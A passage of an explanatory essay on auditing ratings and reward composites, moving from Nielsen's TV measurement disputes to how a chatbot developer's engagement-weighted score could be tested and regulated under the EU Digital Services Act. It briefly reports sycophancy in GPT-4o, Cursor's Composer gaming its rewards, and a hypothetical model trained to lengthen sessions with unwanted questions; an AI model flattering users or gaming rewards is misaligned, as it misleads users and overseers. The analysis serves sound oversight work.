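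Nielsen denied that the meters undercounted minorities. Its spokesman said in CBS News' *Battle Of The Network Ratings* that broadcasters had supported the new technology "until they looked at their numbers". No one in the dispute defended diaries as the better method. People with hundreds of channels and several televisions can't reliably remember what they watched.

David Poltrack, the chief researcher at CBS, pointed to a difference in language between the samples. In the people-meter sample, 21 per cent of the people listed as black were Spanish-speaking, compared with 11 per cent in the diary sample. He thought the true figure was somewhere in between. A larger Spanish-speaking share would lower the ratings of English-language comedies such as *The Parkers*. But even if no Spanish-speaking viewers watched a programme, its rating among black viewers would fall by only 11 per cent, because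 the English-speaking share fell from 89 to 79 per cent. Something else must have caused most of the larger drops. Fox executives suspected that young people weren't pressing the buttons that recorded their presence. Diary keepers may also have written down favourite programmes that they had missed.

The audit confirmed some of the complaints, finding errors in how Nielsen had recorded people's race and origin. HispanicAd's *Los Angeles Times Discloses Details of ‘Secret Audit’* (2004) gives the coalition's summary of a leak to the Los Angeles Times. According to that summary, one in six viewers was wrongly classified as black, which presumably means one in six of those listed as black.

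The audit also found high fault rates. A fault occurs when Nielsen can't use data from a sampled home or person that day. A year later, Tribune Broadcasting told the Senate committee that faults excluded nearly a third of the black and Hispanic men aged 18 to 34 in the New York sample on an average day. Nielsen can give the remaining men more weight, but this works only if the missing men watch the same things. Suppose the sample has 90 young men, 60 of them provide usable data, and 12 of those 60 watch a programme. The reported rating is 20%. If 15 of the missing 30 also watched it, the true rating is 30%, but giving the 60 men equal extra weight leaves the reported rating at 20%.

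Kathy Crawford, who bought local advertising for the agency MindShare, thought broadcasters were using faults as an excuse. She told the senators that the same companies had accredited diary services with even higher fault rates, and that diaries gave them better ratings. She also objected that some large broadcasters had four or five votes each on the council, while an advertising agency had one. She wasn't neutral either, because her clients wanted the new meters, but her comparison with the diaries was a fair test of the broadcasters' motives.

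In May 2004 the MRC's committee withheld accreditation in New York, and Nielsen launched the service a week later. The committee granted conditional accreditation in October, after fault rates improved and Nielsen produced a credible plan for correcting its records of race. George Ivie, who ran the MRC, told senators in 2005 that the new meters were more accurate than the system they replaced, but that Nielsen had been wrong to launch them in some cities before an audit.

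Senator Conrad Burns proposed a law that would have required accreditation before a rating firm could sell a new service. Tribune supported it because broadcasters had no other supplier. Nielsen argued that the law would let the council's members block any method that lowered their ratings. Two channels aimed at black viewers, BET and TV One, also opposed compulsory accreditation. Small channels had reason to worry that large ones could veto new methods. Nielsen promised not to launch another commercial service before an audit, and accreditation remains voluntary.

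### The pandemic undercount

In the summer of 2020, American networks complained that their ratings were falling even though families were stuck at home. Nielsen's chief executive, David Kenny, insisted the panel was as reliable as ever (Tully, 2022, *A maverick CEO is fighting to keep TV's Nielsen ratings on top*).

In May 2021 Nielsen admitted that there were problems with its audience data. Between February 2020 and February 2021, 9,400 of its 41,000 panel homes had misreported their viewing. Nielsen had stopped sending technicians into homes to avoid spreading Covid-19, so some meters sent faulty data and others sent none. The company eventually acknowledged that its figures had been between 1 and 6 per cent too low. The error was much smaller than the share of faulty homes, which is plausible because many of those homes would still have recorded most of their viewing. For example, if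 one home in twenty recorded only half of what it watched, the total would fall by 2.5 per cent.

The Video Advertising Bureau, which represents networks and cable companies, estimated that the undercount cost them between $1.6 billion and $2.3 billion. That is about 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of the $65 billion they earned from advertising in 2021, which is consistent with the size of the undercount. But the estimate assumes that advertisers would have paid the same price per viewer for a larger audience. Nielsen neither confirmed nor disputed it.

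Kenny said that the networks were attacking Nielsen to distract from the viewers they were losing to streaming. They were losing viewers, but Nielsen's count was also faulty, and the real decline made the faults harder to recognise. The networks had good grounds for suspicion but couldn't inspect the meters themselves, and the argument went on for months.

The bureau lobbied the MRC to withdraw Nielsen's accreditation. Nielsen had asked for a pause in accreditation of its national service while it developed a new system. Instead, on 1 September 2021, the MRC suspended accreditation of both the national and local services. S&P Global described the suspension as an opening for buyers and sellers to trade on other data. In December, Nielsen disclosed another error, which had undercounted viewing in places such as bars since September 2020. The bureau estimated the resulting loss at a further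 $700 million.

Nielsen's ratings remained the currency for television advertising after it lost accreditation, because a network that switches to another measure has to persuade its advertisers to accept it. By February 2022, no major television customer had taken significant business away from Nielsen, and its ratings still set the price of 95 per cent of broadcast and cable advertising.

### A small panel that corrects millions of devices

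Even a perfectly maintained panel is too small to measure minor channels precisely. If one home in a thousand is watching a channel, a panel of 41,000 homes will include about 41 of them, and the 95 per cent margin of error will be roughly 30 per cent either way. Data from 10 million set-top boxes and smart TVs, each in a different home, would include about 10,000 homes watching the channel, which would reduce the margin to 2 per cent.

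But device data have errors that don't shrink as more devices are added. People who use an aerial have no set-top box, and a smart TV may not recognise every programme. If homes with these devices are 20 per cent less likely than the average home to watch a channel, its rating will be 20 per cent too low, whether there are 10,000 devices or 10 million.

Nielsen's answer was Big Data + Panel, which it adopted as its national currency in 2025. MediaVillage's *The Biggest Shift in US TV Audience Measurement Methodology in History* explains how this combines panel meters with device data. Some panel homes also send device data, so Nielsen can compare both records of the same television, and it treats its own meter as the more accurate. If the meters record 100 hours of a channel and the devices record 80, Nielsen could multiply the channel's device figures by 1.25 everywhere. Its actual adjustments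 are more complicated, and cover problems such as recorded programmes and sports events that overrun. It also uses statistical models to estimate who is watching in homes without a meter, and weights the combined sample to resemble the population. Most streaming data still come from meters in about 26,000 panel homes, because most streaming services don't let smart TVs measure them.

The MRC accredited the new method. Of 174 networks, 15 lost at least 20 per cent of their all-day audience. All 15 were small, and some complained. Nielsen looked for changes that would help them, but found that any change would hurt other networks and that none was clearly better. For channels this small, a 20 per cent drop could mean that the old panel happened to include too many of their viewers or that the new adjustments were wrong, and the old panel is too small to show which.

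A consultant to Nielsen argues in MediaVillage that the change went well because the old and new ratings differed by less than sampling error would predict. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new ratings include the panel and use it to correct everything else, so they should be closer to the old ones than an independent survey would be. The consultant also concedes that there is no true figure to compare either set with.

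The arguments continued in 2026, including one over how many homes have broadband but no cable service or aerial. Suppose these homes stream for five hours a day, while other homes stream for two hours and watch three hours of ordinary television. If Nielsen raises its estimate of broadband-only homes from 30 to 35 per cent, streaming's share of viewing rises from 58 to 61 per cent, even though nobody's viewing has changed. According to MediaPost's *TVB* (2026), TVB, which represents local stations, warned in July that higher estimates could inflate streaming's audience and undercount ordinary television. An opinion column, MediaPost's *Why Nielsen Keeps Publishing 'The Gouge'* (2026), accused Nielsen of knowingly publishing wrong streaming figures while networks were selling advertising for the coming season.

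Nielsen scheduled seven changes to its US TV ratings method for 31 August. Rijo (2026) explains in *Nielsen sets August 31 for seven changes to US TV ratings currency* that one updates estimates based on a 2024 survey, and another corrects a model that put too many older people in the homes with device data. That error would have hurt channels that sell advertising aimed at young people. Panel members' wristbands, which pick up a programme's sound, will also help count people watching together. Nielsen gave clients preview figures and negotiated the timing and content of the changes under the MRC's oversight. This process was much more open than the one it used in New York in 2004. Nielsen also warned that no one was guaranteed higher ratings.

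### Who could challenge the figures

Metzger told the senators that Nielsen improved when a rival appeared. *Audience Ratings* (Beville, 1988) gives a similar account of the 1980s. In 1983 the British firm AGB proposed an American people-meter service with larger samples and lower prices, and Nielsen responded by testing its own meters on a large scale. AGB later withdrew. In the 1990s Metzger's company built a rival system called SMART, funded largely by $45 million from the networks. Nielsen announced a new meter in 1995, while SMART was under development, but didn't begin installing it until 2005, six years after SMART closed. Although Metzger had an obvious interest in this story, and Nielsen said the meter had needed more than 12 years of research, the timing in both cases supports him.

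A rival count is also a useful check, even if no one uses it to buy or sell advertising. Around 1970, Metzger's firm telephoned people to ask what they were watching at that moment. Its figures for how many televisions were on closely matched Nielsen's, but it consistently found more young viewers and fewer older ones than Nielsen did. The networks and other companies paid for such studies for about 30 years, then stopped around 1999 to save money.

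Nielsen's rivals today include Comscore, iSpot.tv and VideoAmp. When two counts disagree, someone has to work out why. Hessler's *The Future of the Ratings Panel* describes a Nielsen study of the drama *Empire*, which ranked 16th in Nielsen's panel but 38th in device data for the same period. Nielsen said that three quarters of the audience was multicultural and that the device data under-represented such viewers. Nielsen sells a panel, so it stood to benefit from this finding, but the example shows how much a programme's future can depend on which count the industry uses.

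In some countries, broadcasters and advertisers have a joint body that specifies the measurement they want and awards a contract to supply it. Metzger said many people wanted such a body in the United States. Unlike the MRC, it could give the contract to another firm.

Sellers look for undercounts and buyers look for overcounts, which helps to expose errors. But both sides also need a number they can base deals on. As Metzger pointed out, an agency doesn't want to tell its clients that it spent their money based on meaningless figures. Before the 1963 hearings, the industry had mostly ignored signs of misconduct.

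Media companies have also paid most of the cost of measuring their own audiences, as Metzger's earlier figures show. Rating firms pay for their own audits, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to PPC Land's *media rating council*. The MRC reduces this conflict of interest by hiring the accountants itself and funding itself through members' dues.

Viewers have no seat on the council. In New York, News Corp. was a powerful ally for them because the errors also threatened its revenue. If an error had hurt viewers without costing any broadcaster or advertiser money, no member of the council would have had a financial reason to raise it.

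## How can an AI developer's composite be audited and challenged?

Buyers and sellers of television advertising check the ratings because an error costs one side money. Nobody buys or sells anything based on a chatbot company's composite score, so no outsider has the same reason to check it. If the company gives too much weight to thumbs-ups, the harm falls on its users, who can't see the score. Staff, regulators and researchers could still test it.

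The company trains its chatbot on predictions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, session length and next-day return, then compares the finished candidates in an A/B test. A candidate earns one point for each percentage point it adds to the approval rate (the share of ratings that are thumbs-ups), one for each minute it adds to the average session, and one for each percentage point it adds to next-day return. The company is about to release candidate X.

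| Candidate | Approval | Session length | Next-day return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +1.0 | +3.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Y | +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 3.5 |

### Who gives the feedback?

An auditor would start by comparing the people who rate answers with the people who use the product. Suppose daily users make up 20 per cent of the company's users but give 70 per cent of its ratings. X raises approval among daily users from 80 to 84 per cent and lowers it among everyone else from 80 to 74 per cent. If every rating counts equally, approval rises by 1 point (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6). If every user counts equally, approval falls by 4 points (0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 6), and X's score drops from 4 to −1. Y's score doesn't change if its gain is the same in both groups.

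The second calculation assumes that occasional users who rate answers resemble those who don't. Nielsen relied on a similar assumption when it gave extra weight to the young men whose meters worked. The auditor can test the calculation's assumption by asking a random sample of users for a rating, including people who never give one unprompted.

The feedback form also affects the ratings. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, examined 40 popular products with generative AI features. Some collected both praise and complaints on the web but only complaints on a phone. If a company moved users of such a product from the web to its phone app, the product's approval rate would fall even if its answers stayed the same.

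### Does a thumbs-up measure helpfulness?

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied the social sciences' methods for testing validity to computer systems. The table applies each of their seven kinds of validity, as listed in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), to a thumbs-up.

| Kind of validity | What an auditor would ask about a thumbs-up |
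|---|---|
| Face | Do the answers with the most thumbs-ups look helpful to a careful reader? |
| Content | Does a thumbs-up cover everything the company means by "helpful", including accuracy? |
| Convergent | Do thumbs-ups agree with experts' marks for the same answers? |
| Discriminant | Are thumbs-ups unrelated to things that shouldn't count, such as flattery? |
| Predictive | Do users who gave a thumbs-up still think a month later that the answer helped? |
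| Hypothesis | Do thumbs-ups fall when the company deliberately serves a weaker model? |
| Consequential | How does the chatbot change once thumbs-ups become a reward? |

Face validity is the easiest kind of validity to check and the least informative. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares it to a hypothesis test, in that failing can rule a measure out but passing doesn't establish that it is valid. Thumbs-ups would probably pass, since most people who press the button presumably liked the answer.

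Thumb ratings do worse on content validity. In Frik and colleagues' tests, people disagreed about whether a thumb below generated text referred to that text or to the whole feature. Interpretations varied even more when the answer also included recommended products. A developer could therefore penalise a good paragraph because the user disliked a product listed under it.

There is also evidence against discriminant validity, because Claude's users gave more thumbs-ups than usual to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs or actions. Unlike the other kinds of validity, consequential validity depends on what the company does with the measure. Thumbs-ups might be a fair guide to satisfaction when a company only tracks them on an internal chart, but a poor one after it has trained a model for weeks to get them, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o.

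An auditor can't validate a composite by showing that it raises engagement. Milli, Belli and Hardt refused to judge their Twitter model that way because they built it on the premise that engagement and value differ.

At the invented company, the auditor reads a random sample of sessions and finds that two of X's three extra minutes come from users repeating or correcting a request. Without those two minutes, X's original score falls from 4 to 2, well below Y's. The company's logs recorded the time accurately, but it was wrong to assume that longer sessions were better.

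### How much do the weights matter?

The company tells its staff that it treats the three signals equally. To check this, the auditor needs each signal's values for past candidates. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 point for approval, 2 minutes for session length and 0.5 points for return. Session length and return correlate at 0.5, and approval is independent of both. The covariance of length and return is then 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the variance of the composite is:

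1 + 4 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 = 6.25

Session length has an effective weight of (4 + 0.5) ÷ 6.25, or 72 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for approval and 12 per cent for return. In practice, the company has been choosing the candidates with the longest sessions, probably without anyone deciding to.

The next test is to change the weights slightly and see whether the winner changes. On the company's own figures, X loses its lead if a minute is worth less than 0.8 points. If the auditor draws each weight at random between 0.7 and 1.3, Y wins 18 per cent of the time. If X had won under every set of weights, there would be no need to argue about them. Since it didn't, the score settles the choice between X and Y only if someone at the company can explain why a minute should be worth 1 point and not 0.75.

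### Removing a signal, and asking people later

To find out what the reward for session length did during training, the auditor retrains X without it. Suppose 60 per cent of the original X's answers end with a question to the user, compared with 22 per cent for the current model. After retraining, the figure drops to 25 per cent and approval barely changes. The session-length reward had therefore trained X to ask questions that users didn't particularly want.

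This test is expensive because the auditor needs several training runs of each kind to account for chance differences between them. Removing a reward also makes the drift penalty stronger relative to the remaining rewards, so the auditor should check that the retrained models have moved about as far from the starting model as X did. Otherwise, the comparison will partly reflect weaker training.

The last test uses an outcome that the reward doesn't include. The auditor recruits a panel with the right proportions of daily and occasional users, randomly gives each person the current model, X or Y, and asks a month later whether the chatbot was worth their time. Suppose 62 per cent agree for the current model, 58 per cent for X and 66 per cent for Y, with 1,000 people in each group. The margin of error on a difference is a little over 4 points, so X's 4-point fall could just about be chance.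 The 8-point gap between X and Y is very unlikely to be chance, and is a good reason to release Y rather than X.

The panel stays useful only if the company doesn't train on its answers or use them to pick the best of many candidates. Keeping some panel members in reserve for a final check would help.

The tests need very different access.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What an outsider can do today |
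|---|---|---|
| Who gives feedback | Ratings broken down by type of user | Ask a sample of users how often they rate |
| Validity | Rated conversations and independent judgements of them | Recruit people to rate a chatbot's answers, and compare their ratings with experts' marks |
| Effective weights | Weights, and signal values for past candidates | Very little unless the company publishes them |
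| Sensitivity | Weights, and signal values for the candidates | Very little unless the company publishes them |
| Removing a signal | Training code, data and computing power | Run a similar experiment on an open model |
| Panel | Participants and each version of the product | Compare versions that are already public |

Outsiders have run versions of some of these tests. The study of 806 Twitter users' feeds was in effect an outside panel, and Williams and colleagues trained an open Llama model on simulated ratings. Outsiders can find that a product is bad for some people, or that a kind of reward can cause harm, but only the company has the data to connect a harm in its product to a particular weight.

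### What developers promise and publish

Before the GPT-4o episode, the tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good.

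At the same time, OpenAI made smaller promises to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These promises address what went wrong in April, but OpenAI didn't say how serious a tester's doubt has to be or who can overrule it. Outsiders can't see whether a tester objected before a model came out, so they can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping its main promise.

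OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy, at least for its next major model. The August 2025 system card for GPT-5 (a safety report that accompanies the model) compares its sycophancy scores with GPT-4o's, and GPT-5 did much better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, which is sensible but makes a good result on a similar test less convincing. OpenAI also found less sycophancy in a sample of replies to real users. This is stronger evidence, though it depends on OpenAI's own judgement of what counts as sycophantic.

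Other developers have disclosed different details, including the weights in Meta's experiment with heart reactions, the flaws in one of Anthropic's preference models and the ways Cursor's Composer gamed its rewards. These disclosures are useful partly because they are embarrassing, but none would let an outsider recompute the score behind a particular release.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the most relevant law, though it was written mainly for social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Article 27, in the Council of the European Union's text, requires online platforms that use recommender systems to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in deciding what a user sees, and the reasons for their relative importance. They don't have to publish numbers. A platform could presumably comply by explaining that it gives comments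 more importance than likes because comments show more interest, without revealing whether a comment counts twice as much or thirty times as much.

Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the European Commission designates them as very large platforms or search engines. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks" every year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and to consider how their algorithms contribute. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must have access to all relevant data and premises, and can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months or audited it for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will act on the recommendations or justify not following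 them.

This is much stronger than the Media Rating Council's voluntary system. But the auditor checks only whether the company has met its legal duties, not whether its weights are good. A company could carefully assess the risks of its composite, choose weights that many of its users would dislike, and still pass.

Under Article 40, regulators can obtain the data they need to check compliance, and they can ask for explanations of how algorithms are designed and tested. Vetted researchers can get access to internal data to study systemic risks. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Other qualified researchers, including those at non-profits, can get data that is already public on the service.

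On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which made it a practical question whether these duties apply to chatbots. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the services have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so as of December 2026 OpenAI doesn't yet have to meet them.

The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", in a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. It isn't clear how far the duties extend to ordinary conversation. For example, the Act should now cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election, but it may not cover a conversation about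 which of them to vote for, according to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, which draws on reporting by Politico.

Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that Article 34 could cover conversation, because it applies to risks from a service's "related systems" and the chat function may be one. This reading seems to fit the reward used in training. If the same model answers with and without searching the web, a reward weight that makes it more flattering will affect both kinds of answer, and OpenAI could hardly assess the risk for one alone.

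Article 27 is harder to apply because it covers only platforms. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is partly a platform, mainly because users can create and share custom versions called GPTs. It also cites an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 per cent of queries, so treating it only as a search engine could leave out about half of its use. But even if regulators accepted this argument, Article 27 would most naturally cover how ChatGPT recommends custom GPTs. The article concerns why a service suggests certain information, which a training reward influences much less directly than a ranking formula does.

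American state laws have mostly restricted particular designs rather than required audits. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, restrict feeds that use children's data to select content for them, unless a parent consents. California's SB 243, from 2025, requires companion chatbot operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. None of the three laws requires a company to disclose how it weights engagement.

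### Who could contest the weights?

Users supply the signals but have little say in how companies use them. Of the 40 products that Frik and colleagues examined, 32 had a way to give feedback. Most gave no indication of what would happen to it, such as whether it would change the model for everyone or only adjust that user's recommendations. Some disclosed their data practices only after the user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, when the feedback might already have been sent. People can't object to how much weight their thumbs-up gets if they don't know that it may become training data.

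Thirteen American eBay users tried a prototype feedback tool, each with an imagined problem to report. They readily used the thumbs buttons for unhelpful answers. But when the problem seemed serious or technical, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a "report" option or customer support, especially if they assumed the thumbs were only for voting. This is a problem for any composite that uses thumbs ratings, because the worst answers may get fewer thumbs-downs than merely irritating ones.

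Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, adding optional categories and a text box, and offering a separate "Report a problem" link. The categories need careful wording, since participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and rarely thought of harassment. If the categories work, a developer could treat a complaint of harm as grounds for investigation instead of counting it as one more thumbs-down. The participants were few, aged 36 to 70, and all customers of one company, so the study is better for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

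Better feedback forms still don't give users a say over the composite's weights. Frik and colleagues cite Cooper and Zafiroglu's analysis of ChatGPT's feedback interface, which found that the interface encourages quick individual verdicts on performance and discourages collective discussion. Cooper and Zafiroglu suggest exploring more participatory methods.

In a 2019 project called WeBuildAI, researchers asked a Pittsburgh food charity's donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to help build models of how they would weigh concerns such as travel time and poverty when deciding where donations should go. For each donation, the system then combined the models' rankings by Borda count. A chatbot company could similarly ask users how many extra minutes they would accept for a more accurate answer. This would be harder because a chatbot's users want very different things from it,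 whereas the charity's participants knew what a donation was for. A survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries, also cited by Frik and colleagues, found that average scores concealed the preferences of minority groups. A company that asked users to set weights should therefore publish the results by group as well as the average.

Annotators may be the first to notice a bad guideline, such as one that rewards length. But because they rate one answer at a time, they can't tell how much their ratings count against a million heart reactions from users. Engineers and testers can, and they have the best record of raising objections early, though Facebook and OpenAI both went ahead despite their warnings.

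Staff would have more influence if the company had to record each objection, who overruled it and why. An auditor with access under Article 37 could then ask for the record. OpenAI could also use it to show that it takes testers' impressions as seriously as it promised.

### Should companies publish their weights?

Companies have three main reasons to keep a composite's weights private, and the first is to prevent gaming. If a feed's operator announces that replies earn the most points, people who want attention will try to provoke replies. But secrecy doesn't reliably prevent this, since political parties in Poland and Spain worked out what Facebook rewarded without seeing the formula. Secrecy probably handicaps small publishers more than large ones, which can afford to test what the feed rewards.

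The argument that publishing the weights would invite manipulation is weaker still for chatbots, because the company's own model writes the answers. Outsiders could try to influence it by giving many false ratings, but they could do that without knowing the weights. Manipulation is a more realistic risk in search, where Lorente and Gardhouse report that website owners already adapt their pages to appear in ChatGPT's answers. Publishing how ChatGPT chooses its sources might help them do this, but publishing the weights on thumbs ratings and return visits wouldn't help much.

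Trade secrets are a more serious objection. A company may have paid for hundreds of A/B tests to find a good set of weights, which a competitor could then copy for free. But weights are of limited use without the reward models and data they apply to, and X released its working weights in August 2026. Under the Digital Services Act, a company can object to a researcher's request because it would expose confidential information, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data, and a regulator decides within 15 days. Auditors must keep the company's secrets, but the company can't use confidentiality to obstruct the audit.

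Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations, which may contain medical details or the name of someone's employer, but not the composite's weights, which contain no personal data, or averages over large groups of users. An outside panel avoids much of the privacy problem because its members can agree to share their conversations.

Even a company with good reasons to keep its formula private could publish the list of signals it uses, their effective weights and the results of a panel. If the invented company published the weights in its formula, which are 1, 1 and 1, it would look even-handed. Its effective weights would show that session length had 72 per cent of the influence.
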